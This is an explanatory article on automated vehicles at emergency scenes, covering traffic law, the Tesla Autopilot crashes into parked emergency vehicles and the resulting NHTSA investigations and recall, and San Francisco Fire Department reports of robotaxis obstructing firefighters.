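# Automated vehicles at emergency scenes and interference with first responders

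## What an emergency scene asks of an automated vehicle

An automated vehicle (AV) is one whose software does all the driving, at least within set limits. The best-known kind is the robotaxi, which carries passengers around an approved part of a city with no human driver. Robotaxis share those streets with first responders, such as firefighters, police officers and paramedics. An AV sometimes gets in their way by stopping in front of an ambulance, driving over a fire hose or driving past a police cordon. Interference means any AV behaviour that delays, obstructs or endangers responders, with or without a collision.

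An AV can encounter both responding vehicles and emergency scenes. A responding vehicle is an ambulance, fire truck or police car travelling to a call with lights and siren on, and it usually passes within seconds. An emergency scene is the stretch of road that responders have taken over with their vehicles, hoses, cones, flares, tape and people on foot. A scene can occupy a street for hours and keeps changing throughout.

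### A fire on a city street

For a fire in a five-storey apartment building, the San Diego Fire-Rescue Department's *Mid-Rise Response* (2025) lists a first-alarm response of five engines (which carry pumps, hose and a tank of water), two ladder trucks, two battalion chiefs, an ambulance and a search-and-rescue unit. The response to a house fire can be nearly as large. The Sacramento Regional Fire Departments' *Residential Structure Fire* lists four engines, two trucks, two chiefs and a medic unit for a dwelling of one to three storeys, and the same again for a second alarm.

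Emergency vehicles arrive at different times. The officer on the first fire engine radios a description of the building and any smoke or flame, then either starts fighting the fire or takes command of the crews still on their way.

The engine is the first barrier against traffic. The Phoenix Fire Department's *Safe Parking While Operating in or Near Vehicle Traffic* (2018) requires crews to angle it 45 degrees away from the kerb, so that it shields the work area and steers motorists around it. Crews keep the side with the pump controls away from oncoming cars to protect the firefighter who works there. Montgomery County's training for emergency drivers (2018) uses the term "blocking" for placing a vehicle at an angle to halt or divert traffic in one or more lanes. When the incident is at an intersection or near the middle of the street, Phoenix crews block every exposed side. At a building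 fire, the ladder truck's parking spot determines how much of the wall the ladder can reach, so San Diego's engines leave the inside position free for it.

The first fire engine can pump water from its own tank, but the tank soon runs dry, so a second engine commonly lays a wide supply hose on the road from a hydrant that may be hundreds of feet away. *Large-Diameter Hose*, an article in the trade journal Fire Engineering, explains that many departments rely on a single supply line and that one small car can put it out of action. A car with low ground clearance usually gets stuck on top of the hose. When the driver tries to get off, the spinning tyres rapidly wear a hole in the hose, or the hot catalytic converter melts through it. An electric robotaxi has no catalytic converter, but its tyres could still wear through the hose. Firefighters inside the building may then lose the water that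 protects them.

Crews set out cones while this is happening. In Phoenix the first company to arrive sets them and later companies extend the line, adding flares at night. The recommended starting distance is 65 feet on a 25 mph street and 105 feet at 40 mph. Crews often have to improvise, and Caltrans' *Control of Traffic Through Traffic Incident Management Areas* (2026), a chapter of California's traffic control manual, lets responders begin with whatever devices they have on hand, provided these create no unnecessary new hazard. Someone may string caution tape across the street.

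Police officers close the streets around the fire. According to Fire Engineering's *Safe Placement of Apparatus on Roadways at Nonstructural Fires*, chiefs routinely call the police early when apparatus and hose are filling the streets. An officer then stands in the intersection and turns cars away with hand signals.

The steps overlap, and their order varies from fire to fire. An AV that reaches the block early may find one fire engine parked at an angle and no cones. Fifteen minutes later, the same block may have a dozen vehicles, several hoses and an officer waving traffic down a side street.

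### What the law requires of a driver

Traffic law in the United States is mostly state law, but the duties look much alike from state to state. California's will serve as the example. When a responding vehicle approaches, a driver there must:

- yield, drive at once to the right-hand edge of the road, clear of any intersection, and stay stopped until the vehicle has passed, under section 21806 of the California Vehicle Code;
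- continue through the intersection before pulling over, if already inside it, as the California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* (from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles) instructs;
- stay at least 300 feet behind afterwards. The Arizona Legislature set the distance at 500 feet behind a fire engine on its way to an alarm.

At an emergency scene the duties are different:

- Stay out of the block where the fire department is working, unless a firefighter or police officer directs the car in. If the nearest intersection is more than 300 feet from the emergency, section 21707 of the California Vehicle Code closes only the road within 300 feet. The closure lasts until the fire official in charge indicates that the emergency is over.
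- Do not drive over a fire hose unless a ramp or similar device protects it, under section 21708 of the California Vehicle Code. Section 1218 of New York's Vehicle & Traffic Law has a similar ban, which the fire official in command can waive.
- Obey any order from a police officer or firefighter, even where it conflicts with signs, signals or laws.
- Move over and slow down when passing a stationary emergency vehicle with its lights flashing.

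These duties can conflict. Suppose a car correctly pulls to the right for a fire engine, and the engine then stops at a fire 100 feet ahead. The car is now inside an emergency scene. Arizona forbids parking in that block, and California forbids operating a vehicle there without direction, so instead of staying put, the car should now leave when someone waves it out. No traffic signal marks the change, but a human driver usually recognises it on seeing firefighters jump down with hose.

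### Driver assistance and robotaxis

SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016. Trefz, Ivie and colleagues (2025) reproduce the scale in *First Responder Interactions with Automated Vehicles*, a study for the Texas Department of Transportation. At Level 0 a human does all the sustained driving. Level 1 software controls either steering or speed, and Level 2 software controls both, but at both levels a human remains the driver and must watch the road. At Level 3 the software does all the driving in certain conditions, and a human must take over when alerted. Level 4 software also drives only in certain conditions, but within them it needs no human to take over. Level 5 software would have no such limits.

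Tesla Autopilot is a Level 2 driver-assistance system, so the person in the driver's seat must notice a fire engine parked across the lane, but may have stopped paying attention. A robotaxi operates at Level 4 and has no such person, so the software and the company that runs it must handle everything in the lists above. Teslas on Autopilot have hit parked emergency vehicles, and robotaxis have driven into fire scenes and blocked fire trucks.

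### Perceive, predict, plan

An AV's software repeats three steps many times a second: perception, prediction and planning. In perception, it turns data from cameras, radar and usually lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with positions, speeds and types. Many AVs also carry microphones to pick up sirens. In prediction, it estimates where each moving object is likely to go over the next several seconds. In planning, it compares possible paths for the car and chooses one that avoids collisions, follows traffic rules and makes progress. Some developers now train one large neural network across all three steps, but the car still has to do each of them.

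An emergency scene can cause problems at every step of automated driving. A hose is a low, flat shape on the road, and the software has to detect it and distinguish it from debris. A firefighter dragging that hose may walk backwards across three lanes, which is hard to predict because pedestrians seldom do it. Planning is harder still because most AVs rely partly on a detailed stored map of lanes, speed limits and signals. When a fire closes a road, the map may still show an open lane and the signal may still be green.

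A green light does not settle the right of way when an emergency vehicle is on its way to a scene. The Arizona Legislature's section 28-624, on authorized emergency vehicles, lets the driver pass a red signal after slowing down. Caltrans' manual states that emergency lighting at the scene "provides warning only", gives no effective traffic control and can confuse approaching drivers when there is too much of it. The lights can therefore alert an AV to a problem ahead, but they don't indicate which way it should go.

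Cones are ambiguous too. The California DMV teaches drivers that cones in a work zone will guide them through it. At a fire, a row of cones may mean that nobody should enter, and a gap in the row may be left for an ambulance. Human drivers infer the meaning from smoke, hoses, angled trucks and people in helmets, and they get it wrong often enough that Phoenix's crews train never to trust traffic. But a confused driver can look at an officer and go where the officer points.

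### Driving in and stopping in the way

In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) presented the views of San Francisco's fire, police and transport officials at a hearing of the state commission that licenses robotaxi services. They sorted interference into two categories, "driving" and "stops". "Driving" covers intrusions into a scene, erratic movement near one, and contact or near misses with people and equipment. "Stops" covers AVs that block a responding vehicle's route or the way in or out of a fire station.

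The danger of driving into an emergency scene is obvious. The danger of stopping there is less so, because on most roads an AV that can no longer handle the situation should stop. When an AV cannot continue its trip safely, it enters a stable stopped state that engineers call the minimal risk condition. "Risk" here mainly means the risk of a crash. A robotaxi stopped in a city lane with its hazard lights on is unlikely to hurt anyone in a collision, and it usually delays the drivers behind it only a little.

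The same stop can delay a fire engine behind the vehicle. Human drivers make this mistake as well. ABC15 (2025), a Phoenix television station, rode with an engine crew and watched a driver stop for the siren in the middle of the road without pulling over, so the engine had to swing into the oncoming lane to get past. Nicholson and colleagues note that a fire can double in size in a minute and that in a heart attack "time is muscle". Neither point describes a delay that an AV caused, but both explain why a fire department counts a stationary car as a hazard.

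Software cautious enough to stop whenever it meets something unfamiliar will enter fewer emergency scenes but leave more cars blocking streets that fire engines need. To avoid both entering scenes and blocking streets, an AV has to recognise a closed road early enough to turn off and, if it is already inside, drive out when a firefighter tells it to.

An AV that cannot do this alone may request remote assistance from staff who respond to its queries or suggest a path, usually without steering it directly. This works for a double-parked van but is slow at a fire. The San Francisco officials said that eye contact, simple gestures and talking in person are much faster, and that an officer directing traffic cannot safely leave the intersection to talk to a remote adviser about one vehicle.

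Operators can also try to keep their cars away from emergencies. A geofence notice is an official message telling an AV operator to keep its vehicles out of a marked area, and San Francisco's officials wanted operators to set up these exclusion zones faster. But someone first has to learn of the fire, mark the area and send the notice, and the first engine may be parked across the street before that happens.

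### Limits and tests

Every Level 4 vehicle is designed to drive only under certain conditions, including particular roads, speeds and weather, which make up its operational design domain. A developer might limit its cars to one city and keep them off the streets in heavy snow. Emergency scenes are hard to exclude in this way because a street within the domain can become a fire scene in minutes. A rule excluding them would work only if the car, or someone supervising it, could tell that it was approaching one.

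Developers test their software on roads and tracks, but mostly in simulation, where a computer generates the traffic and the software drives a virtual car through it. The situations come from a scenario library, which developers build from recorded drives, crash reports and cases written by engineers. One entry might be a pedestrian stepping out from behind a bus. The simulator can run it thousands of times with different speeds, distances and light, and repeat the runs whenever the software changes. This is much safer and cheaper than waiting for the event on a real street, but it tests the software only against situations that someone has recorded or imagined.

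A car can pass all its tests, have every sensor working, and still drive across a charged hose because it wasn't designed to avoid hoses. The international standard ISO 21448 calls this kind of hazard a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design is inadequate for the situation even though no part has failed.

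## Tesla Autopilot crashes into parked emergency vehicles, from 2018

On the morning of 22 January 2018, a Tesla Model S ran into the back of a fire truck on Interstate 405 in Culver City, California. Autopilot was steering the car and controlling its speed. The fire crew had responded to a collision in the northbound lanes about 25 minutes earlier, and their truck was parked diagonally across the southbound carpool lane with its emergency lights on. A highway patrol car on the left shoulder also had its emergency lights on. Nobody was in the fire truck, and the Tesla's driver reported no injuries.

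Federal investigators later counted fifteen more crashes like it up to January 2022, a few of them into road maintenance trucks. The Culver City crash has the most detailed public record. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but cannot order a recall, obtained the car's data and published its findings in *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019).

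### The last fifteen seconds at Culver City

Autopilot's cruise control holds the speed the driver sets and slows to keep its distance from a slower vehicle ahead. This driver had set it to 80 mph (he remembered setting 65), but traffic was heavy, so the Tesla mostly followed other cars. Seven seconds before the crash, it was going 21 mph behind a large SUV or pickup that was slowing.

Three to four seconds before the crash, the larger vehicle moved right to get round the fire truck. Engineers call this a cut-out, where the lead vehicle leaves the lane and reveals a stationary one. With nothing left to follow, the cruise control accelerated the car towards 80 mph. The system detected a stationary object and sounded a collision warning only 0.49 seconds before impact, when the car was doing about 31 mph and was less than 7 metres from the truck. Automatic emergency braking did not activate,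 and the driver neither braked nor steered.

An attentive driver could probably have stopped. Based on the recorded speeds, the Tesla was about 35 metres from the truck three seconds before impact. At 21 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly needs about 20 metres to stop. The NTSB likewise concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

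The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel, that he kept a light touch on the wheel with his hand resting on his knee, and that he never saw the truck. A witness travelling alongside thought he was looking down at a phone. Phone records ruled out calls and texts but not other uses. Autopilot was on for 29 minutes of the trip and detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds. It detected no hands in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds, but no alert was due yet because that version of the software allowed ten minutes of hands-off driving in slow traffic.

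In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB faulted both the driver and the car. It said the driver did not respond to the truck because he was inattentive and relied too much on Autopilot, which he had used in ways Tesla warned against. It also said Autopilot's design had "permitted the driver to disengage from the driving task". In a statement carried by Fortune (2019), Tesla responded that drivers using Autopilot were safer than those driving without assistance, and that the car repeatedly reminds drivers to stay attentive and blocks Autopilot if they ignore the warnings.

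### Eleven crashes, then sixteen

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator that can order recalls, opened investigation PE21-020 on 13 August 2021. NHTSA had identified eleven crashes since January 2018 in which a Tesla hit a vehicle at a first-responder scene. Autopilot, or its cruise control alone, was on during the approach in every case. Most of the crashes happened after dark, at scenes with flashing vehicle lights, flares, cones or an illuminated arrow board.

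The investigation covered about 765,000 cars, and Fortune (2021) reported that the crashes had injured 17 people and killed one. The person killed was a 23-year-old passenger, who died when a Model 3 hit a fire truck on an Indiana highway in December 2019, according to Popular Science's *Teslas keep hitting emergency vehicles, and now the government is investigating*.

On 8 June 2022 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, covering an estimated 830,000 cars. It explained the decision in *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022). The agency had dropped one of the eleven crashes, in Laguna Beach, because the vehicle the Tesla hit was out of traffic with no lights on. It had added six others, for a total of sixteen. At least one of the six, in Mount Pleasant, South Carolina, involved a crash attenuator truck, a maintenance vehicle with a cushion on the back to protect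 road workers.

NHTSA's findings do not all rest on the same crashes:

| Finding | Crashes it rests on |
|---|---|
| Forward collision warning came on just before impact in most cases | All 16 |
| Automatic emergency braking acted in about half | All 16 |
| Autopilot gave up control less than one second before impact, on average | All 16 |
| The scene would have been visible to the driver for 8 seconds, on average | Those with video (number not published) |
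| No driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact | 11 with detailed data |
| The car detected hands on the wheel before impact | The same 11 |

All sixteen crashes happened on controlled-access highways. NHTSA did not publish the cars' speeds, but a car at 65 mph covers about 29 metres a second, so eight seconds before impact it would be about 232 metres away. Stopping from that speed takes roughly 100 metres, including a second and a half to react, so a driver watching the road would typically have had more than twice the distance needed. If Autopilot disengaged one second before impact, the car would have been only 29 metres away and would have hit before most people could reach the brake.

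The eight seconds is an average, and some drivers had much less time. In the Culver City crash, the SUV blocked the driver's view of the truck until three or four seconds before impact.

### Why a car might not brake for a truck in its lane

Radar-based cruise control has long had trouble with stationary objects. Radar measures how fast the gap to an object is closing. For a car doing 65 mph, the gap to a vehicle ahead doing 55 mph closes at 10 mph, so the system can identify that vehicle as traffic. The gap to a parked fire truck closes at 65 mph, but so does the gap to every bridge, sign gantry, guard rail and drain cover. A radar that measures height poorly cannot easily distinguish a gantry over the lane from a truck in it. Braking for all of these would be dangerous, so designers commonly give stationary radar returns little weight unless a camera also detects a vehicle in the way.

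Unnecessary braking is also a problem, and designers who make a system more likely to brake for stationary objects risk more of it. In July 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation of Teslas that slowed suddenly at higher speeds with no obstacle ahead. It cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers but added that closing the case was not a finding that no defect existed.

Tesla told the NTSB that emergency braking on the Culver City car required the radar and the camera to agree, and that a complex or unusual vehicle shape could delay or prevent classification. This fits the general account. But the camera data were not available, and the NTSB did not report how the radar had treated the truck, so it is only an inference that the car filtered out the truck as a stationary object. The record does establish that the car detected the truck far too late.

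Cut-outs, in which the car ahead moves out of the lane, make the problem harder because they leave the sensors little time. Tesla's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle, especially above 50 mph when the car ahead moves out of the way. The Culver City car was travelling at less than half that speed when the SUV left the lane. Other makers' systems also had trouble. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, examined driver assistance in ten models in 2018, and the NTSB noted that several did poorly when approaching a stationary vehicle.

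The angle of the parked vehicle may also matter. Responders often park across a lane on purpose, and Phoenix's fire crews do so at 45 degrees. On a highway, nearly every vehicle ahead of a car in its lane faces the same way as the car. In a heavily redacted answer to an earlier NHTSA inquiry, Tesla described its collision warning and emergency braking as designed to detect vehicles pointing in the same general direction as the car. Tesla had validated the braking for front-to-rear collisions.

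A detector trained mostly on the backs of vehicles learns a fairly consistent pattern of two tail lights on a body somewhat narrower than the lane. A fire engine 9 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, parked at 45 degrees, spans about 8 metres of road and shows a side and a corner. Tests that include only vehicles parked in line with the lane would not reveal a weakness in detecting angled ones. Tesla has not published what its detectors were trained on, and NHTSA did not report the angles of the parked vehicles in its sixteen crashes. The angle is a plausible contributor, but there is less direct evidence for it than for the cut-out.

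### Flashing lights in the dark

Flashing emergency lights can make a vehicle harder for a camera system to recognise at night. For *PaniCar* (2025), Feldman, Shams and colleagues mounted red and blue flashing lights on a white Honda Civic. They filmed it for 30 seconds through the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, with the lights off for the first half and on for the second. They ran the video through four widely used object detectors, which identify objects in an image and give each a confidence score from 0 to 1. Driving software typically discards any object that scores below a chosen threshold.

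The scores for the Civic stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, dipping below 0.4 for three of the detectors. In the worst case the researchers illustrate, one detector's score was 0.98 in a frame with the lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on.

They attribute this to lens flare, light that scatters inside the lens and changes the colours of the car in the image. Two further tests support this explanation. When they filmed blue flashing lights, the confidence scores rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same flash rate that a separate light sensor measured. When they filmed another car repeatedly as daylight faded, one detector's lowest score with the lights on fell from 0.95 in bright daylight to 0.59 in full darkness. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not make up for the missed detections.

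The result is consistent with most of NHTSA's first eleven crashes happening after dark. However, the researchers had no access to Tesla's detectors. They tested public ones trained on a general collection of photographs, and they acknowledge that the real causes of the crashes may differ. The effect was also intermittent. In one test with red and blue lights, only about a fifth of the frames scored below 0.4. If the lights flash 1.3 times per second, a car at 65 mph travels about 22 metres between flashes, so a detector that recovers in between would have about ten chances to detect the vehicle over 232 metres. Flicker therefore seems more likely to delay braking than to hide the vehicle completely. It is also unlikely to explain the Culver City crash, which happened at 8:40 in the morning.

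In an article on Ben-Gurion University's site, *Emergency Vehicle Lights Can Screw Up a Car's Automated Driving System*, Ben Nassi, one of the researchers, argued more broadly that the type of vehicle cannot be what causes the crashes, because ambulances, police cars and fire trucks have different shapes and sizes. But the vehicles were also all standing still on or beside a fast road, so lights were not the only thing they had in common.

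A gap in the training data may partly explain why detectors miss emergency vehicles. Feldman and colleagues found that a well-known collection of 100,000 driving images from Berkeley lacked emergency lights flashing at night. They added artificial lights to about 27,500 night images and retrained copies of the detectors on them. The retraining, combined with a filter that removes flare, raised the average confidence of two detectors by 0.20 and their lowest scores by 0.33.

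The researchers sent their findings to NHTSA and Tesla. NHTSA replied that it knew of some driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla thanked the researchers but treated the matter as tampering with the car's surroundings, which its reward scheme for security flaws does not cover.

In September 2021, a month after NHTSA opened its investigation, Tesla sent its cars a software update to improve their detection of emergency lights in low light. NHTSA wrote to Tesla that October for details. There is little public evidence of how well the update worked. One of the sixteen crashes happened after the update, in January 2022 at Desert Center, California, but NHTSA did not report whether that car had the new software.

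In most of the sixteen crashes, the driver got a collision warning, so the car had detected something, but very late. NHTSA has not published a technical explanation for the delay. Filtering, angle and flare could each have contributed, to different degrees in different crashes.

### Inattentive drivers, or a design that invites inattention

Tesla holds the driver responsible. In its 2023 recall report, it described the driver as the operator of the vehicle, who must keep both hands on the wheel, watch the road and intervene when necessary. On this view, a driver who hits a fire truck that was clearly visible for eight seconds has misused the system.

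NHTSA accepted that drivers misused Autopilot, but wrote in 2022 that misuse does not necessarily rule out a defect, particularly if the design makes the misuse foreseeable. In the agency's view, the maker of a Level 2 system has to consider how people will actually behave when supervising it.

NHTSA's best evidence from emergency scenes comes from the eleven crashes with detailed data. In all eleven, the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel, but no driver took evasive action in the seconds when it would have helped. Nine of the cars showed no attention alert until the last minute before the crash, and four of those nine showed none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use. Most of these drivers were therefore doing what Tesla asked, according to the measure it had chosen.

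The NTSB had already criticised how Autopilot monitored drivers after a fatal crash in Florida in 2016 involving the system. Autopilot judged attention from small turning forces on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply without looking at the road. The board recommended better monitoring to six carmakers. By August 2019, Tesla was the only one that had not replied.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 reported Autopilot crashes, most of them apparently not at emergency scenes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. The first-responder crashes are among the 211, but the agency gave no separate count for them. It could measure how long the hazard had been in view for 109 of the frontal crashes, and in 59 of those it was five seconds or more. Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82 percent of drivers braked less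 than a second before impact or not at all.

These numbers show that drivers failed to react, but not that Autopilot made them inattentive, and Tesla could cite them in its own defence. NHTSA's argument about the design rests more on its comparison with other makers' Level 2 systems. The other systems it tested paused lane-centring when the driver adjusted the steering, then resumed it. Autopilot resisted the driver's adjustment and then switched its steering off, which the agency thought would discourage people from taking part in the driving. NHTSA also objected to the name "Autopilot", since rivals mostly use words such as "assist". It called Tesla an outlier for combining weak checks on attention with a system that does so much of the driving.

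That comparison is a matter of expert judgement. NHTSA chose not to rely on a simple comparison of crash counts, because Tesla collects crash data over the air while most other makers wait for customers to report crashes. It had a similar objection to Tesla's published crash rates, which typically count only crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only 18 percent of police-reported crashes. There is strong evidence that a hand on the wheel was a poor sign of attention, but it is harder to tell from what NHTSA has published how much more inattention Autopilot causes than its rivals.

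NHTSA reached its formal conclusion on 25 April 2024, in *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). It found that Tesla's weak system for keeping drivers engaged did not suit Autopilot's permissive capabilities, and that the mismatch left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency said this had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes.

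### Recall 23V-838 and whether it worked

By then Tesla had already recalled almost every car it had sold in the United States with Autopilot's steering feature. It filed recall 23V-838, covering 2,031,220 cars, on 12 December 2023 after two months of meetings with NHTSA. In the filing, Tesla said it disagreed with the agency's analysis and was acting "in the interest of resolving" the case, but conceded that Autopilot's controls may not be sufficient to prevent misuse in certain circumstances.

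The cars received the remedy as a software update. In a letter to Tesla dated 6 May 2024, *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA listed its five parts:

- an option to switch Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk instead of two, after which a driver who overrides the steering also cancels the cruise control;
- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic lights and stop signs off the highway;
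- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore the warnings;
- larger alerts, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y.

All of this concerns the driver and does not change how the car recognises a fire truck across its lane. That is consistent with NHTSA's diagnosis, but the same approach would not work in a robotaxi, which has no driver to alert.

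On the day NHTSA closed the main investigation, it opened another, RQ24009, to check whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes involving cars that already had the new software. Owners also had to turn on part of the remedy themselves and could easily turn it off again. Tesla had released other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, but had not included them in the recall.

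In its letter of May 2024, NHTSA said it had found 20 crashes of updated cars, nine of them frontal, but did not report whether any took place at an emergency scene. It counted any crash in which Autopilot had been on during the preceding 30 seconds, so a crash still counted if Autopilot gave up control just before impact. Engineers at NHTSA's test centre covered the cabin camera of an updated car and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. An inattentive driver might therefore get no earlier warning than before if the camera isn't working. Twenty crashes are too few to judge the remedy by, especially without the number of miles driven, and NHTSA asked Tesla for the mileage before and after the update.

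NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, about 99 percent, had the new software by late January 2026. NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded its follow-up investigation by early October 2026, almost two and a half years after opening it. It has not published a conclusion on whether the recall reduced crashes.

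## The San Francisco Fire Department's reports, 2022 to August 2023

In 2023 California's regulators tracked robotaxi collisions but not interference with fire trucks, according to *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*, a Los Angeles Times story republished by the trade magazine Firehouse. Although a Tesla that hits a fire truck usually leads to a crash report, a robotaxi that stops in front of a fire station may leave no official record. Most of the evidence from San Francisco comes from forms that firefighters filled in.

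Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, ran most of the city's driverless cars. In *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*, Kerr reported for NPR that nearly 500 self-driving cars, some with safety drivers, were on the city's streets in August 2023.

### How the forms came about

San Francisco's fire officers use an "unusual occurrence" form to report odd events on duty to the head of the department. The form passes up through the chiefs, who add comments. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023), a collection of these forms, begins with an incident at 4:06 a.m. on 5 April 2022. Engine 12 was heading to a fire with lights and siren on when it came up behind a rubbish truck whose driver was out collecting. The engine would normally have gone round, but a Cruise car with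 nobody in the driver's seat came the other way and stopped alongside the truck, blocking the engine until the truck's driver ran back and moved it.

City officials later told the state that this had slowed the response to a fire that caused injuries and property damage. Cruise confirmed the incident but said its car had correctly yielded, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The traffic code requires drivers to stop for a siren, but the stopped car blocked the only gap.

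The chiefs' comments became more critical over the following year. One called the cars a nuisance in April 2022. In January 2023 another wrote that a car stopping on a hose should be grounds for ending the programme, and by April several described a daily problem. In June 2023 the department renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site that published the reports.

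The city's transport agency combined the forms with emergency calls from the public and reports from other city workers, then removed duplicates. In a letter to NHTSA, the City and County of San Francisco (2023) counted 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by 16 August 2023, many of them ordinary traffic blockages. It considered this an undercount because police officers, school crossing guards and parking officers often couldn't stop work to write a report. Incidents at police scenes are therefore especially likely to be missing.

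On 7 August 2023, Nicholson and colleagues told the state commission that neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or got in responders' way. Cruise had answered NHTSA's questions about retrieving stranded cars and how long that took, but the public version of its answers omits the figures.

The fire department's own total rose quickly. Tumlin, Chang and Hillis (2023), in *San Francisco Comments on the Draft Resolution*, summarised 18 forms at the end of May. By June the department had logged at least 39 incidents since the start of the year. On 7 August the city put the 2023 figure at about 50, and by the next day the total since the first form had reached 55. Kerr said the 55 incidents took place over six months, whereas Firehouse's *Despite Public Safety Concerns, CA Driverless Taxis Get Green Light* gave a year and a half. The longer period fits the forms, the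 first of which dates from April 2022.

More cars, longer operating hours and more diligent reporting could each explain part of the rise. A veteran firefighter told Mission Local (2023) that the cars used to run only after 2 a.m., when there was room to go around them, but were now out in the daytime.

The number of forms only approximates the number of obstructed emergencies. In March 2023, two Cruise cars blocked a ladder truck that was returning from a call without lights or siren. In April, a Cruise car drove into a hose drill outside Station 14, and two officers each filed a form about it. The forms also describe only what firefighters could see, not what a car's software had detected.

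### Five kinds of interference

The city sorted the fire department's reports into five types, two involving stops and three involving driving. These incidents illustrate each type:

- Obstructing travel to an emergency: on 21 March 2023 a Waymo turned left across the path of a battalion chief on Palou Avenue and stopped in front of the chief's vehicle, which had its lights and siren on. It moved after about a minute.
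- Obstructing the way in or out of a station: on 9 May 2023 a Waymo stopped behind a fire truck that was reversing into its station on Webster Street. A remote attendant could not move the car, so the truck drove round the block to let it out.
- Contact or a near miss with people or equipment: on 12 June 2023 a firefighter on foot was guiding a reversing engine near Lincoln Way and had to get out of the path of a Cruise car. Without the guide, the engine hit an empty parked car.
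- Intrusion into operations: on 5 August 2023 a Waymo parked between a fire engine and a burning car, so the crew had to carry a charged hose around it.
- Unpredictable driving near a scene: on 29 March 2023 a Cruise car stopped about 8 feet behind an engine on Mission Street, then moved about 5 feet closer. When it finally left, it turned into the oncoming lane before correcting itself.

### Cars inside the scene

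On 22 January 2023, a Cruise car kept rolling towards firefighters and their hoses at a fire on Hayes Street. One firefighter shouted at it twice while banging on the bonnet, then smashed a window, and the car stopped. Mission Local's account of the report gives no duration for the incident.

Two days later, at Laguna and Hayes streets, a crew was putting out a fire on the pavement. Their engine was in the middle of the road with all its emergency lights on. A Cruise car approached quickly and stopped between the engine and the crew, on top of their hose. The firefighters could not move it. An officer reached an operator through the car's intercom, and the car moved after another five minutes. The officer reported no injuries and no damage to the hose reel.

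On 9 February a Waymo car approached a fatal explosion and fire in the Sunset District, where police were closing off the area. Body-camera footage shows it moving slowly towards a hose that firefighters had just filled with water. An officer shouted at it to stay and lit a flare in front of it, but the car kept moving. Police eventually got it into park in the middle of an intersection and waited for Waymo to collect it. Neither Mission Local nor Kerr reports how long this took.

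The most clearly marked scene was on Clay Street on 21 March, during a violent windstorm. Falling trees had brought down overhead trolleybus wires, and firefighters closed the block between Hyde and Leavenworth streets with caution tape and sandwich boards. Two Cruise cars drove through the tape at Hyde, caught a low-hanging wire on their roofs and continued through a second line of tape at Leavenworth. The wire tightened as the cars went uphill, and they stopped in the intersection. Two Cruise employees arrived, took manual control and backed the cars half a block downhill to release the wire. The reporting officer did not record how long that took.

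The wires were dead because the fire crew had earlier asked the transit agency to cut the power, although Mission Local called it a lucky break. That precaution protected anyone near the cars, but the cars had still dragged a heavy cable through a closed street. The officer noted that a live wire would have made the incident much more hazardous.

Firefighters had more success stopping a car on Sacramento Street on 20 April. A Cruise car halted beside Engine 51 at a working fire, then edged forward, close to firefighters and a supply hose. An officer had the engine's driver chock a front tyre, which held the car in place. After about eight to ten minutes, Cruise's remote operator backed the car out while the officer stopped traffic to make room.

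Two other cars stopped before going ahead. In June 2022, a driverless car stopped at large charged hoses on Anza Street, then drove over them at 10 to 15 mph. At the April 2023 drill, a Cruise car stopped at the cones, then entered the work area and drove through the spray. All three may have detected an obstacle, but they drove on as though the road were open.

Stopped cars could also be hard to remove. On 18 April a Cruise car stopped about ten feet behind an engine at a working fire on Howard Street. The crew tried to disable it, but it stayed for about ten minutes and then drove off by itself. A chief commented that engine drivers could not be expected to put out cones or flares at every fire to educate the cars. In July another Cruise car stayed beside an engine at a fire on Balboa Street for about half an hour.

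### Blocked stations

Robotaxis blocked fire station driveways, which should be easier for an AV to handle than fires because they stay in the same place and can be mapped. Nicholson and colleagues pointed out to the commission that California also bans stopping within 15 feet of a station driveway.

On 4 May 2023 a driverless car kept a crew at Station 36 from leaving for a dumpster fire. Firefighters got out and tried to move the car but couldn't. The call was minor and the crew was no longer needed, and the car drove off as the fire truck backed into the station. On 16 May three Cruise cars blocked the same station.

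On 5 June a Waymo blocked Engine 2 from leaving its station on Powell Street during an urgent call. A Waymo employee tried to override the car, which took more than two minutes to move. Two days later a Waymo blocked the engine again, and putting the car into manual mode took more than eight minutes. Firehouse reported that another station had to send an ambulance to a medical emergency because of blocked driveways.

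### What harm the forms record

Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson acknowledged in June 2023 that robotaxi incidents had not killed or injured anyone. Some incidents did damage equipment. On 9 May, for instance, a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose outside Station 2, and a fire official put the cost at several thousand dollars.

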